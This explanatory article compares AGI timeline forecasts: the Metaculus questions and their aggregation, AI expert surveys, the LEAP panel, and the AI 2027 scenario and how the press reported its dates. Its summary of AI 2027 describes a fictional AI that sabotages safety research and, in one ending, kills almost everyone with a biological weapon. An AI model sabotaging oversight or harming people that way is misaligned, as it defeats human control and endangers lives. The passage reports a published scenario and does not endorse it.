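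The weak question may still be open largely because nobody has run the tests. The Loebner contest has not been held since 2019, so somebody would have to organize a substitute. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%*, one participant thought a developer could train an existing model on the exam, the pronoun questions and the game together. Another agreed that this already seemed possible but said no one appeared to have done it.

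For the general question, the exam and programming tests are well within reach of current models, so the likely obstacles are the model car and the two-hour conversation. The rules, copied on Manifold, allow the question to be settled in three ways: a system passes every test in a demonstration, its developers credibly state that it would, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts votes that it qualifies. The official date is the day when someone first described the system in public, so the answer could be a date that has already passed.

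### From 1,900 curves to one date

A forecaster on either question enters a probability curve over possible dates. Metaculus keeps each person's latest curve, numbers the curves from oldest to newest, and gives curve number n a weight proportional to e^√n. It then combines the weighted curves into one and reports that curve's median as the headline date, called the "community prediction".

The weights heavily favour recent forecasts. If 1,900 people have active forecasts, the latest 60 or so carry half the weight. With 20 forecasters, the latest five carry just over half. Metaculus chose this rule to make the community prediction respond to big changes in opinion without being very sensitive to outliers.

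The site also withdraws old forecasts automatically, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime. Both AGI questions run until about 2200, so a forecast from 2020 can stand for 18 years, and during that time only the weights reduce its effect on the result.

Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question first opens, because early forecasts might bias later ones. That period ended long ago for both AGI questions. A new user now sees the current median on the question page, and the entry form lists the community's quartiles beside the user's own, although users can switch the display off. Users could therefore anchor on the community's forecast, but the display does not prove that they do.

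### The dates since 2020

The earliest medians below come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a news story from about spring 2023 that gave no ranges. Two readings from March 2026 come from Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Brackets contain the interquartile range, and dashes mark missing figures.

| Date of reading | Weak question | General question | Source |
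|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet open | The Decoder |
| About spring 2022 | Oct 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| About spring 2023 | Jan 2026 | Oct 2031 | The Decoder |
| Feb 2025 | – | Apr 2030 (Oct 2026 to Apr 2038) | Metaculus |
| Jul 2025 | May 2027 (Dec 2025 to May 2030) | – | Metaculus |
| Aug 2025 | Apr 2027 (Jan 2026 to Jun 2030) | Jul 2032 (Nov 2027 to Dec 2041) | Metaculus (weak), Metaculus (general) |
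| Late Oct 2025 | Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028 to Jun 2045) | Metaculus |
| 15 Mar 2026 | – | Sep 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 Mar 2026 | – | Aug 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| Between May and Oct 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 (23 Sep 2026 to 1 Nov 2029) | 8 Nov 2030 (26 Mar 2028 to Oct 2036) | Metaculus |

The last row can't be dated more exactly. Its medians come from a copy of a Metaculus page saved on 26 October, which listed them beside an already settled question about Italian gas storage on 15 May 2026. The weak question's 25% date, 23 September, suggests the medians are from before that day, but the rules allow forecasters to assign probability to past dates.

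The general question had nearly the same median in February 2025 and mid-2026, but its interquartile range shrank from 11.5 years to 8.5. Forecasters had come to think that arrival before 2028 and arrival after 2036 were both less likely. Anyone who repeated only "2030" both times would have missed this change.

### What happened to the dates in the press

The Decoder handled the questions fairly well. It described both, explained which was weaker, and listed several of the tests, though it mistakenly called the model car a car. But it put "human-like AI by 2026" in its headline, using the weak question's date without the word "weak". January 2026 passed with the question still open. Readers couldn't tell how surprising that was, because the story gave no range around the date.

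The investment firm ARK Invest plotted the forecast number of years until AGI on a slide, *AI Is Accelerating Faster Than Forecasters Anticipated* (2024). The slide summarized the general question's tests and showed eight years remaining as of January 2024. A second line showed AGI arriving even earlier if forecasters kept making the same error. Since then, every reading in the table has put the general median between 2030 and 2033. A forecast that has moved a long way in one direction need not keep moving that way, because forecasters who expected further movement would already have changed their predictions.

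TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) cites Metaculus for a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. These figures match the general question in late 2025, but the article doesn't identify the question or mention any test for AGI. Its opening describes the change as a shift in "expert" opinion, although anyone can forecast on Metaculus.

JLW Newsletter's *The Five-Year Mirage* (2026) did distinguish the two questions. It reported a median of 2031 in February 2026, but a month later Metaculus showed September 2032. The newsletter also reported a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and took this to mean that one in four forecasters expected AGI by then. That misreads the combined curve, because every forecaster could give AGI a 25% chance by 2027 even if none expected it by then.

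Both of these articles gave the 25% date but left out the 75% date, which in late October 2025 was June 2045. Readers therefore had little idea how late AGI might come. Another outlet, gentic.news, labelled the Metaculus date "HLMI" (high-level machine intelligence), but neither Metaculus question uses that milestone, which comes from surveys of AI researchers.

### Did the forecast start at 2050, 2060 or 2070?

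Accounts of how far the Metaculus date has fallen give different starting points, mainly because Metaculus has two AGI questions. The 2050 figure is the median on the weak question in early 2020, when about 20 people had forecast.

The 2070 figure seems to come from a graph of the years remaining until AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* described a fall in the Metaculus estimate from 50 years to five within four years. The five-year figure fits the general question, whose median was 2030 in early 2025. Counting 50 years from 2020 gives 2070, and TechBullion made that conversion.

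The 2060 figure is harder to trace. JLW Newsletter charted it as the 2020 value, but the closest match is mid-2057, which the general question showed in about 2022. The chart may use a different point on the general question's curve or a rounded value. TechBullion put 2060 in its headline and 2070 in its text, after first giving "expert" estimates as a range from 2060 to 2070.

Some histories of the Metaculus forecasts include figures for dates before the questions opened. ARK Invest's chart starts in 2019 and shows an average forecast of 80 years until AGI for the period before OpenAI announced GPT-3 in spring 2020, but the general question did not open until that August. Longterm Wiki gave a Metaculus figure of "2070+" for 2018, when neither question existed, and used the weak question's date of November 2027 for 2026. The general question's median in March 2026 was 2032, so about five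 years of that 43-year drop come from the change of question.

### Why the dates moved

Between about spring 2022 and spring 2023, the weak median fell by almost 17 years and the general median by about 26. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that period, and The Decoder named progress in language models as the probable cause. The two questions use different tests, so an oddity in one set of tests can't easily explain why both dates fell. 80,000 Hours also found that all five groups of forecasters it reviewed had shortened their estimates in recent years. Most of those groups do not use the Metaculus rule for combining forecasts.

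In hindsight, the shift does not look like hype. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress the most.

But the weak question's median moved later, from January 2026 in 2023 to September 2027 in mid-2026. If AI was improving faster than people expected, the date for an easy milestone should have moved earlier. Some delay is natural as years pass without an announcement. The rest probably reflects the question's wording, since better models do not bring the date forward if no one tests them on Montezuma's Revenge and in a Loebner-style contest.

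A third Metaculus question, on the delay between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, makes the definitions look even stranger. Its median in mid-2026 was 28 months. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median date for general AI. The same calculation in October 2025 put superintelligence almost three years before general AI.

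The mismatch may come partly from arithmetic, because medians do not add exactly, and partly from different forecasters, because only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question by mid-2026, against about 1,900 for the general one. It would also make sense if forecasters thought a superintelligent system might exist before anyone had shown it assembling a model car. Whatever the cause, the general question's date is a poor guide to when its forecasters expect AI to surpass people.

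A median date can depend as much on who is forecasting as on the event being forecast. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, included a question about an advanced AI milestone with tests much like the general question's. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists a median of 2060 for 32 to 34 superforecasters and 2046 for 23 or 24 experts, a 14-year gap under the same criteria. The number of forecasters on Metaculus's weak question grew from about 20 in 2020 to 747 in 2023 and about 1,800 in 2026, and Metaculus did not select them to keep the mix constant. Newcomers impressed by ChatGPT could have made the median date fall further in 2022 and 2023, even if the evidence also persuaded existing forecasters.

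The aggregation rule magnifies this effect. Between February and August 2025, the number of forecasters on the general question rose from 1,499 to 1,741, and the median moved from April 2030 to July 2032. If none of the original 1,499 had updated their forecasts, the 242 newcomers would have held about 95% of the weight, and the median could have moved that far without anyone changing their mind. Some earlier forecasters must have updated too, but the median alone doesn't show how much each group contributed.

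So the large fall of 2022 and 2023 is good evidence that informed people came to expect AI much sooner, even if the exact size of the fall is uncertain. The swings of one to three years since then are much weaker evidence of a change in expectations. When a newspaper reports one of them as a change in the outlook for AI, the swing may have happened only because a few dozen different people submitted forecasts.

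### Arguments over whether to trust them

Defenders of Metaculus treat its dates as a rough average of informed opinion, useful for following changes even if nobody should adopt the dates as their own. When Epoch AI combined judgment-based forecasts in its review of timelines, it gave Metaculus a weight of 0.23, more than it gave Cotra or Karnofsky but less than it gave Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record.

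Metaculus' track-record page at one time showed an average Brier score of 0.126 for its community predictions on all subjects and 0.237 on AI. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a probability and what happened, so zero is perfect and always answering 50% gets 0.25. AI questions may be harder, but good results on elections are still a weak reason to trust the site about AGI. Neither AGI question can produce a final score until someone meets its criteria.

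The sharpest dispute is over whether a system that passed the tests would be general. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, a critic argued that the tests other than the Turing test are narrow tasks, and that a developer could train one network on all the tests for publicity. The person who started the discussion replied that the tests are so varied because one system must pass them all, and that such a system could do many other things.

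The critic answered that the rules forbid combining separate programs but do not forbid special training. A single network trained on an exam, a word puzzle and a game would still be unified. If some forecasters assume a ban on special training and others do not, their combined date mixes answers to two questions. The critic's reply is convincing for the weak question's narrower tests, but less so for a two-hour conversation with hostile judges, who can ask about anything. The critic thought the result of that conversation would depend heavily on who the judges were.

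Traders in the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the system that settles the general question would not deserve to be called AGI. Only seven people had traded, and the market's creator will decide the answer by personal judgment, so the figure is weak evidence.

Other critics accept the forecast distributions but object to using the median as the headline number. *Metaculus and medians* gives the example of a forecast of monkeypox infections, for which the site displayed a community prediction of about 248,000. The same combined distribution gave a 10% chance of at least 4.95 million infections. The site reported the median correctly, but a health official who planned for 248,000 cases would have missed the outcome most worth preparing for.

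The person who started the forum discussion made a similar argument about AGI, saying that because it threatens all human life, governments should treat the 10% date as their deadline instead of the median. The original poster read a website that combined several forecasts, including those on Metaculus, as giving a 10% chance of AGI in 2026. The critic replied that an early date for passing these tests doesn't show when AI will become dangerous, and suggested forecasting the automation of AI research directly. The original poster had already seen that this question might be settled too late to act, since settling it would take an AI that could match the best researchers at AI companies.

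## Why do expert surveys give such different years?

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so readers who want expert opinion often turn to surveys. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led since 2016. In the 2023 round, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at all human work by 2047 under one description of that work, and by 2116 under another.

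Grace's team writes to researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences or journals. In the first round, 352 of the 1,634 people contacted replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The team received 738 replies in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, when 15% of those contacted took part. The 2023 invitation kept the topic vague and offered $50, so that people with strong views about AI would not dominate the results. The team ran a fourth round in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed its results as "coming soon" in 2025.

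### Every task or every job

The earlier date is for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The later date is for "full automation of labor", when machines can do the same for every occupation. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, even if no employer adopted it.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
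|---|---|---|---|
| Total replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Every task, 10% date | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% date | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every job, 10% date | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every job, 50% date | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the tasks question and 774 answered the jobs question. The figures come from the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. (The journal version gives 2136 for jobs in 2016.)

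Jobs are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every job. The jobs date should therefore be no later than the tasks date, but it was at least 69 years later in all three survey rounds.

Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People answering the jobs question may therefore have allowed for wars or bans, but this can't easily explain the whole gap. In Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers for AI Impacts, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), the tasks curve reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. No single probability of a permanent halt to AI could explain the gap on its own, because moving the 50% date from 2047 for tasks to 2116 for jobs would take a probability of nearly 40%, while moving the 10% date from 2027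 to 2037 would take nearly 70%.

Earlier questions may also have affected the answers. Before giving a date for all jobs, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common choices, with 91 answers, were computing and mathematical jobs, the respondents' own line of work. Someone who has just thought about a job that is hard to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or ignored the instruction about adoption. The survey team raised most of these possibilities but said it did not know the cause.

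A third estimate is much closer to the tasks date. The team asked researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they entered it, then projected that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compared with 24 years for tasks and 93 for jobs. This method ignores any acceleration and covers only one area of AI per person, but it suggests that the jobs date, 2116, is the outlier.

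Respondents may not pay much attention to the exact threshold in a definition. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. That is easier than beating workers at every task, yet the date for a 50% chance was about 2060, the same as in a 2022 survey that asked about every task. The two surveys had different respondents and were taken in different years, so this is only weak evidence.

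### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

As an experiment, the team also asked a random half of the respondents how many years it would take for each milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. They asked the other half for the probability of reaching each milestone within fixed periods, which were 10, 20 and 40 years for the tasks question.

In 2023, the combined 50% date for all tasks was about 2040 (17 years away) among people who gave years and about 2057 (34 years away) among people who gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 falls between them because it gives the two groups equal weight.

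The raw answers that Adamczewski published show the same split. Among people who gave years, the median response was an even chance within 20 years and a 90% chance within 50. Among people who gave probabilities, the median was a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. Opinions also varied widely within each group. Among those who gave years, the middle 70% of answers for an even chance ranged from 7 to 50 years.

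The survey team doesn't know which wording gives more accurate forecasts. Anchoring could explain why the answers differ, because each version gives respondents a set of numbers to start from. But the experiment compared two kinds of question without varying the numbers within either kind, so it can't show that anchoring caused the difference.

The 17-year gap between answers to the two wordings is larger than the 13-year fall in the tasks date between 2022 and 2023. The fall still looks like a real change of opinion, because the team used both wordings in both rounds. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37. The team invited authors from more conferences and journals in 2023, but those from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else.

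The overall forecast moved from 2060 to 2047 between the two rounds, but forecasts for individual tasks hardly changed. The rounds shared 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song, and their 50% dates moved earlier by an average of only one year. Eleven of them moved later.

### How thousands of answers become one date

The survey team fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, averages the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%.

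Fitting the curves distorts some answers. The team used gamma distributions, which have only two adjustable numbers, so each curve can match two of a respondent's points exactly but usually not all three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put that chance at 99.98%. Adamczewski tried flexible curves that pass through all three points, and the combined result barely changed.

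Using the mean instead of the median matters much more. If three researchers give chances of 1%, 10% and 90% by 2040, the mean is 34% but the median is 10%. If they give 20%, 95% and 99% by 2100, the mean is 71% and the median is 95%. The mean curve is higher than the median curve in the early years, because a few people expect AI soon, and lower in the later years, because a few still doubt it will come. It therefore spreads the forecast over a longer period.

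Other ways of combining the answers can give extreme responses too much weight. The team recorded "never" as 100 million years, so a few extreme answers can greatly raise the mean. The mean time until a 50% chance of machines doing every task was 1,310 years, while the median was 20. Adamczewski also considered averaging the odds in a way that gives extreme forecasts more weight, but so many respondents gave probabilities of 0% or 100% that these answers would have determined the result.

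### A spread instead of a median

Adamczewski treated the tasks and jobs questions as two wordings of one question and gave them equal weight. He then took the median probability for each year.

| Forecast from the 2023 survey | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, mean of curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every job, mean of curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

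The jobs date in the table is 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116. The jobs curve takes more than seven centuries to climb from 50% to 80%. Where the curve is this flat, a small change in the average probability moves the date by decades, which helps explain how the jobs date could fall by 48 years between 2022 and 2023.

Adamczewski recommends describing his result as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, without giving the median of 2073. He expects readers to remember any single number they see, whereas two dates at least remind them that the forecast is a distribution. He also thinks publishing the tasks and jobs results separately lets readers pick the one that suits them.

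Experts also disagreed with one another. The middle half of respondents gave full automation a chance of between 1% and 60% by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103. The narrow shaded band around the average curve in the survey's earlier charts showed only how precisely the team had measured the average. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would have covered almost the whole chart. Researchers may not realize how divided they are. When the team asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at every task, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot".

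His case for showing the range is stronger than his case for these particular dates. He had "very high" confidence that showing the range of responses was an improvement, "moderate" confidence in merging the two questions, and "very low" confidence in using the median. Yet merging the questions and using the median together put the 20% date at 2048, 17 years later than on the tasks curve. The 20% date matters more than the 50% date to a government preparing for an early arrival. His shortest suggested summary, that full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103, also omits the one-in-five chance that it comes sooner.

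### The 2050 forecast from 2026

A newer survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), regularly questions a standing group of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert date of 2050 for AGI.

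The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts gave median dates of 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%. The median superforecaster also answered 80%, but the group's median date for a 50% chance was slightly earlier, at 2047.

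The date by which the experts see an even chance of AGI is later than 2050, because they put the chance of agreement before 2100 at only 80%. It is about 2057 if the probability rises evenly between the published dates. This figure is rough, because it treats the medians of many people's answers as if one person had given them.

Other forecasts made in 2026 gave much earlier dates. Some were for easier milestones, such as automating the work of programmers, but differences in definition can't explain the whole gap. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2030 for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher skill level than the 90th percentile LEAP requires. LEAP's cost limit could make its date somewhat later, and so could the wait for a majority of the panel to accept that AGI exists.

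The panel also seems to have expected slower progress. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the software tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take human experts. When the survey opened, the best system could do 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings. Todd later found that AI experts in general had expected too little progress.

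The choice of respondents can matter as much as the question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group in which half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, 17 years earlier than the 2047 date for the same milestone. About 73% of the group reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Epoch AI noted that such views are fairly common among people who work on AI safety. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, apparently describing the same group, also gives a median of 2030 but defines the milestone as beating humans at every *cognitive* task, whereas Epoch AI thought the milestone seemed to include robotics.

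### Which dates people repeated

The tasks date is repeated much more often than the jobs date. Adamczewski looked at a small sample of 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, taken from the first two pages of Google Scholar results. Of the seven that gave at least one of the two dates, six gave only the tasks date and one gave both.

The press and policy researchers did much the same. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* put the tasks date in its headline when the journal version came out in October 2025, and said researchers had released the survey "this month", although the respondents had answered two years earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists 2047 among its key findings and mentions "full automation" under the limitations of surveys, as an example of how wording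 changes the answers. That is a fair reason to mention it, but the placement makes 2047 look like the result and the jobs date like a measurement problem, when the survey gives no reason to trust one wording more than the other.

Sceptics sometimes make the opposite choice. In a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who distrusted AI executives' forecasts cited 2116 as the median expert's date for automating all jobs and left out 2047. The commenter also misread 2116, which comes from the mean of the respondents' curves, not the median expert's answer.

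Some writers cite the survey without giving either date. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025), a study of Swedish public opinion, cites the survey as evidence that experts disagree. The only year the paper gives for AGI is the Metaculus median of 2031, which it contrasts with "more conservative academic predictions".

At least one writer has repeated LEAP's date along with its definition of AGI. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), the Korean blogger Jason Lee asks whether anyone will be able to score a prediction of AGI in 2027, which he takes from an investor's annual report, and compares it with LEAP's 2050. He points out that the investor didn't define AGI, and he includes LEAP's thresholds for skill and cost. But his opening summary gives 2050 as the median without mentioning that it is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, or that the experts saw a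 one-in-five chance that it won't.

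## What happened when AI 2027 put a year in its title?

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose a year themselves and put it in the title of AI 2027, whereas other people reduced Cotra's forecast, the Metaculus curves and the expert surveys to single years.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario that runs month by month from mid-2025 to 2030. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote it, and Scott Alexander reworked the drafts to make them more engaging. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that speed up its own research. In March 2027 it starts using superhuman coders, which can do any programming task that an AI company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. China steals OpenBrain's best model, and its race with the United States tightens. By December 2027 OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI much better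 than the best humans at every cognitive task.

Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, they keep racing, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, they slow down for a few months and switch to a safer way of building AI, and humanity survives.

### The model beside the story

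AI 2027 also came with technical supplements, including a model of when superhuman coders would arrive. One of the model's two variants extrapolates METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. The forecaster has to judge how fast that length will grow and how long a task a superhuman coder must be able to handle.

In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in early 2026, Lifland recalled giving a 45% chance to steady exponential growth in task length, 45% to growth in which each doubling comes faster than the last, and 10% to something slower. If task length doubles every four months, it grows about a thousandfold in 40 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, task length becomes infinite in the same 40 months, because the doubling times add up to 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months.

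In arguing for the faster curve, Lifland says AI should eventually beat people at tasks of any length, at which point the measure has no upper limit. He also thinks that someone who can complete a 100-year project needs few new skills for a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many. But he called the difficulty of setting the curve's shape one of the method's two biggest limitations, along with wide disagreement about how capable an AI must be to replace programmers.

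The two variants gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for superhuman coders. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the supplement, adapted the models and arrived at 2032. Its forecasters expected research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention to slow the work, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026).

### Why the title said 2027

The year in AI 2027's title predates the scenario's forecasting model. Lifland wrote a first draft of the scenario in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. Kokotajlo thought AI systems were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that developers had barely begun to train them on such tasks. He also couldn't find a benchmark he expected to remain unsaturated beyond 2027. METR had not yet published its measurements of the length of tasks AI systems could complete.

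By April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. AI 2027 kept its original dates because moving the story's events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting. Lifland told AXRP that the forecast of how quickly AI would improve after automating coding had influenced the spacing of events, but that the timelines work mainly explained the team's reasoning. The year in the title therefore did not come from the timelines model.

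The team could still defend 2027 as a mode. Lifland said that everyone on the team considered it one of the most likely years, or close to the most likely, which is compatible with a lot of doubt. According to *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, Kokotajlo saw roughly a 50% chance that 2027 would end without even superhuman coders. The scenario's introduction is less specific than its title, describing superintelligence by the end of the decade as "strikingly plausible".

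AI 2027 does not choose the most likely event at every step, however. Lifland gave the example of something extraordinary that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome would never include it, yet the chance that it happens at least once in the 32 months from publication to December 2027 is 62%. AI 2027 therefore includes some unlikely events on purpose, and Lifland thought it probably has too few.

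AI 2027 has two endings, partly out of worry that a single one would look too confident. But both endings follow the same path through most of 2027, so the fork showed readers that the outcome was uncertain but not that the date was too.

### What a named year gains and costs

Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, believes a concrete story feels more pressing than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to finish it. The response was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He thinks the name helped draw attention to timelines, more than the team had anticipated, and that many readers came away believing, correctly in his view, that AGI could arrive soon. Nobody surveyed readers before and after they read AI 2027, so this is his impression of its effect.

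Putting a year in a title can also draw attention to an early outcome that a median doesn't show. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2030, but he still gave it about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. A title with 2030 in it would have been closer to his median but less useful to anyone deciding whether to prepare for AGI in 2027.

The strongest argument for the format is that people can check a dated story long before its end, whereas a median of 2028 alone would have left nothing to grade in 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the team found that numerical measures of AI progress had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, the 23 months from publication to superhuman coders would become 35, ending in March 2028, and superintelligence would arrive in about May 2029. This estimate is crude because progress in the story speeds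 up as AI takes over more of the research.

Events are harder to grade than numbers. FutureSearch pointed out a close match: the scenario's AI becomes a good hacker as a by-product of learning to code, and Anthropic gave the same explanation for the hacking ability of its Mythos Preview model in April 2026. FutureSearch also drew a much looser comparison between a line about sidelining "AI safety sympathizers" within the project and the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic. Anyone looking for parallels in a long, detailed story will find some, and FutureSearch admitted that it could not measure how many details were right.

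But readers may take the year as a firm prediction and stop listening to the forecasters once it has passed. Before 2027 had passed, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus announced in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming that year and that even Kokotajlo now agreed it probably would not come this decade. But Kokotajlo's date at the time was "around 2030", so he saw the chances of AGI this decade as not far from even. Marcus also argued that such stories are practically marketing for AI companies, which raise money by persuading investors that AGI is close.

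Another weakness of the title is that it doesn't say what happens in 2027. Ross Douthat, introducing Kokotajlo on the New York Times podcast Interesting Times, told listeners that "some kind of machine god may be with us" by 2027. The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* linked the year to the end of the world, which happens in 2030 in the story, and only in one of its endings. Other journalists took 2027 to be the year AI would write code on its own.

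(The group's next big scenario also has a year in its title, AI 2040. As Axios' *First look* (2026) explains, it proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, so that year is a goal. Anyone who lines up the two titles as forecasts will conclude that the group has moved its date back by 13 years.)

### Many readers for the story, few for the model

The story reached a large audience. *AI 2027 vs. Reality* reports nearly a million visits to the story's web page, though some visitors may not have read it. Vice President JD Vance reportedly read the story.

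There is much less evidence that people read the technical supplements. The newspaper articles discussed below retell the plot and compare it with a newer model, but none of those available in full mentions the medians of the 2025 timelines model. The Independent calls the story itself "the AI 2027 model". Lifland was disappointed by how little good work others had built on the project, given the attention it got. A few people sent in alternative scenarios, which he found less exciting than he had hoped.

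The people who did examine the model closely found mistakes. Lifland credited Peter Johnson with the first useful corrections. The best-known critique, by a writer who uses the name titotal, objected among other things to a graph that the team had posted on Twitter. The graph seemed to show how the length of tasks AI could do would grow on the way to superhuman coders in March 2027, but titotal showed that the curve did not closely resemble the model's typical runs that reached superhuman coders in that month. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed, apologized, and paid titotal $500 under their bounty scheme for corrections.

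titotal also argued that the faster-than-exponential curve had little evidence behind it and that its exact shape was arbitrary. The authors conceded that their choice of shape was fairly arbitrary but still thought growth of that kind plausible. A good deal of the case for 2027 depended on it. A revised version of the model gave superhuman coders a chance of about 25% to 40% by the end of 2027. Lifland acknowledged that the chance would be significantly lower for someone who ruled out the faster curve, though still above 10%.

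The revised version had medians of 2029 and 2030. Lifland had put it online without announcing it, for which he also apologized. So by mid-2025 the model's medians were about two years later than the year in the title, but only people who looked for an update would have known.

In the discussion afterward, one reader complained that the technical details looked like free parameters tuned to fit the authors' intuitions. Lifland replied that he had tried not to tune them but probably had, implicitly and to some extent. He and Kokotajlo maintained that their timelines model was the best available. Even the best available model could give dates that nobody should trust to within a few years, and the critics mostly complained about how objective this one looked.

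### How the newspapers found a seven-year delay

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. He said the authors' timelines had been longer than 2027 when they published and were now a bit longer still. His estimate was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

At the end of December the group released its AI Futures Model, with a website where visitors could change the inputs. By default, the site showed a run that used Lifland's median inputs, because he was the first author, and a note at the top left identified them as his. In that run, AI automated coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence arrived in 2034.

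The Guardian's story also ran in the Irish Examiner, under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. It reported that the authors now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and superintelligence in 2034. The 2027 date was the mode, or single most likely year, of an earlier forecast. The new dates came from a single run using Lifland's median inputs, although the article opened by saying that Kokotajlo had rolled back his own timeline. The article quoted Kokotajlo's post on X but ended the quotation just before "around 2030", the only part that gave his date.

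In a January 2026 correction, AI Futures Project also accused The Guardian of implying that the team had been confident about 2027. That seems only partly fair, because the article explained that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines.

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* made the same comparison, after correctly describing 2027 as the most likely year. It included Kokotajlo's "around 2030" and his remark about uncertainty, but then reported "about a three-year delay" along with a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. The scenario had put superintelligence in late 2027, so the new date would mean a seven-year delay. The article had combined Kokotajlo's date with the result of a model run on someone else's inputs, and did not mention that the two disagreed.

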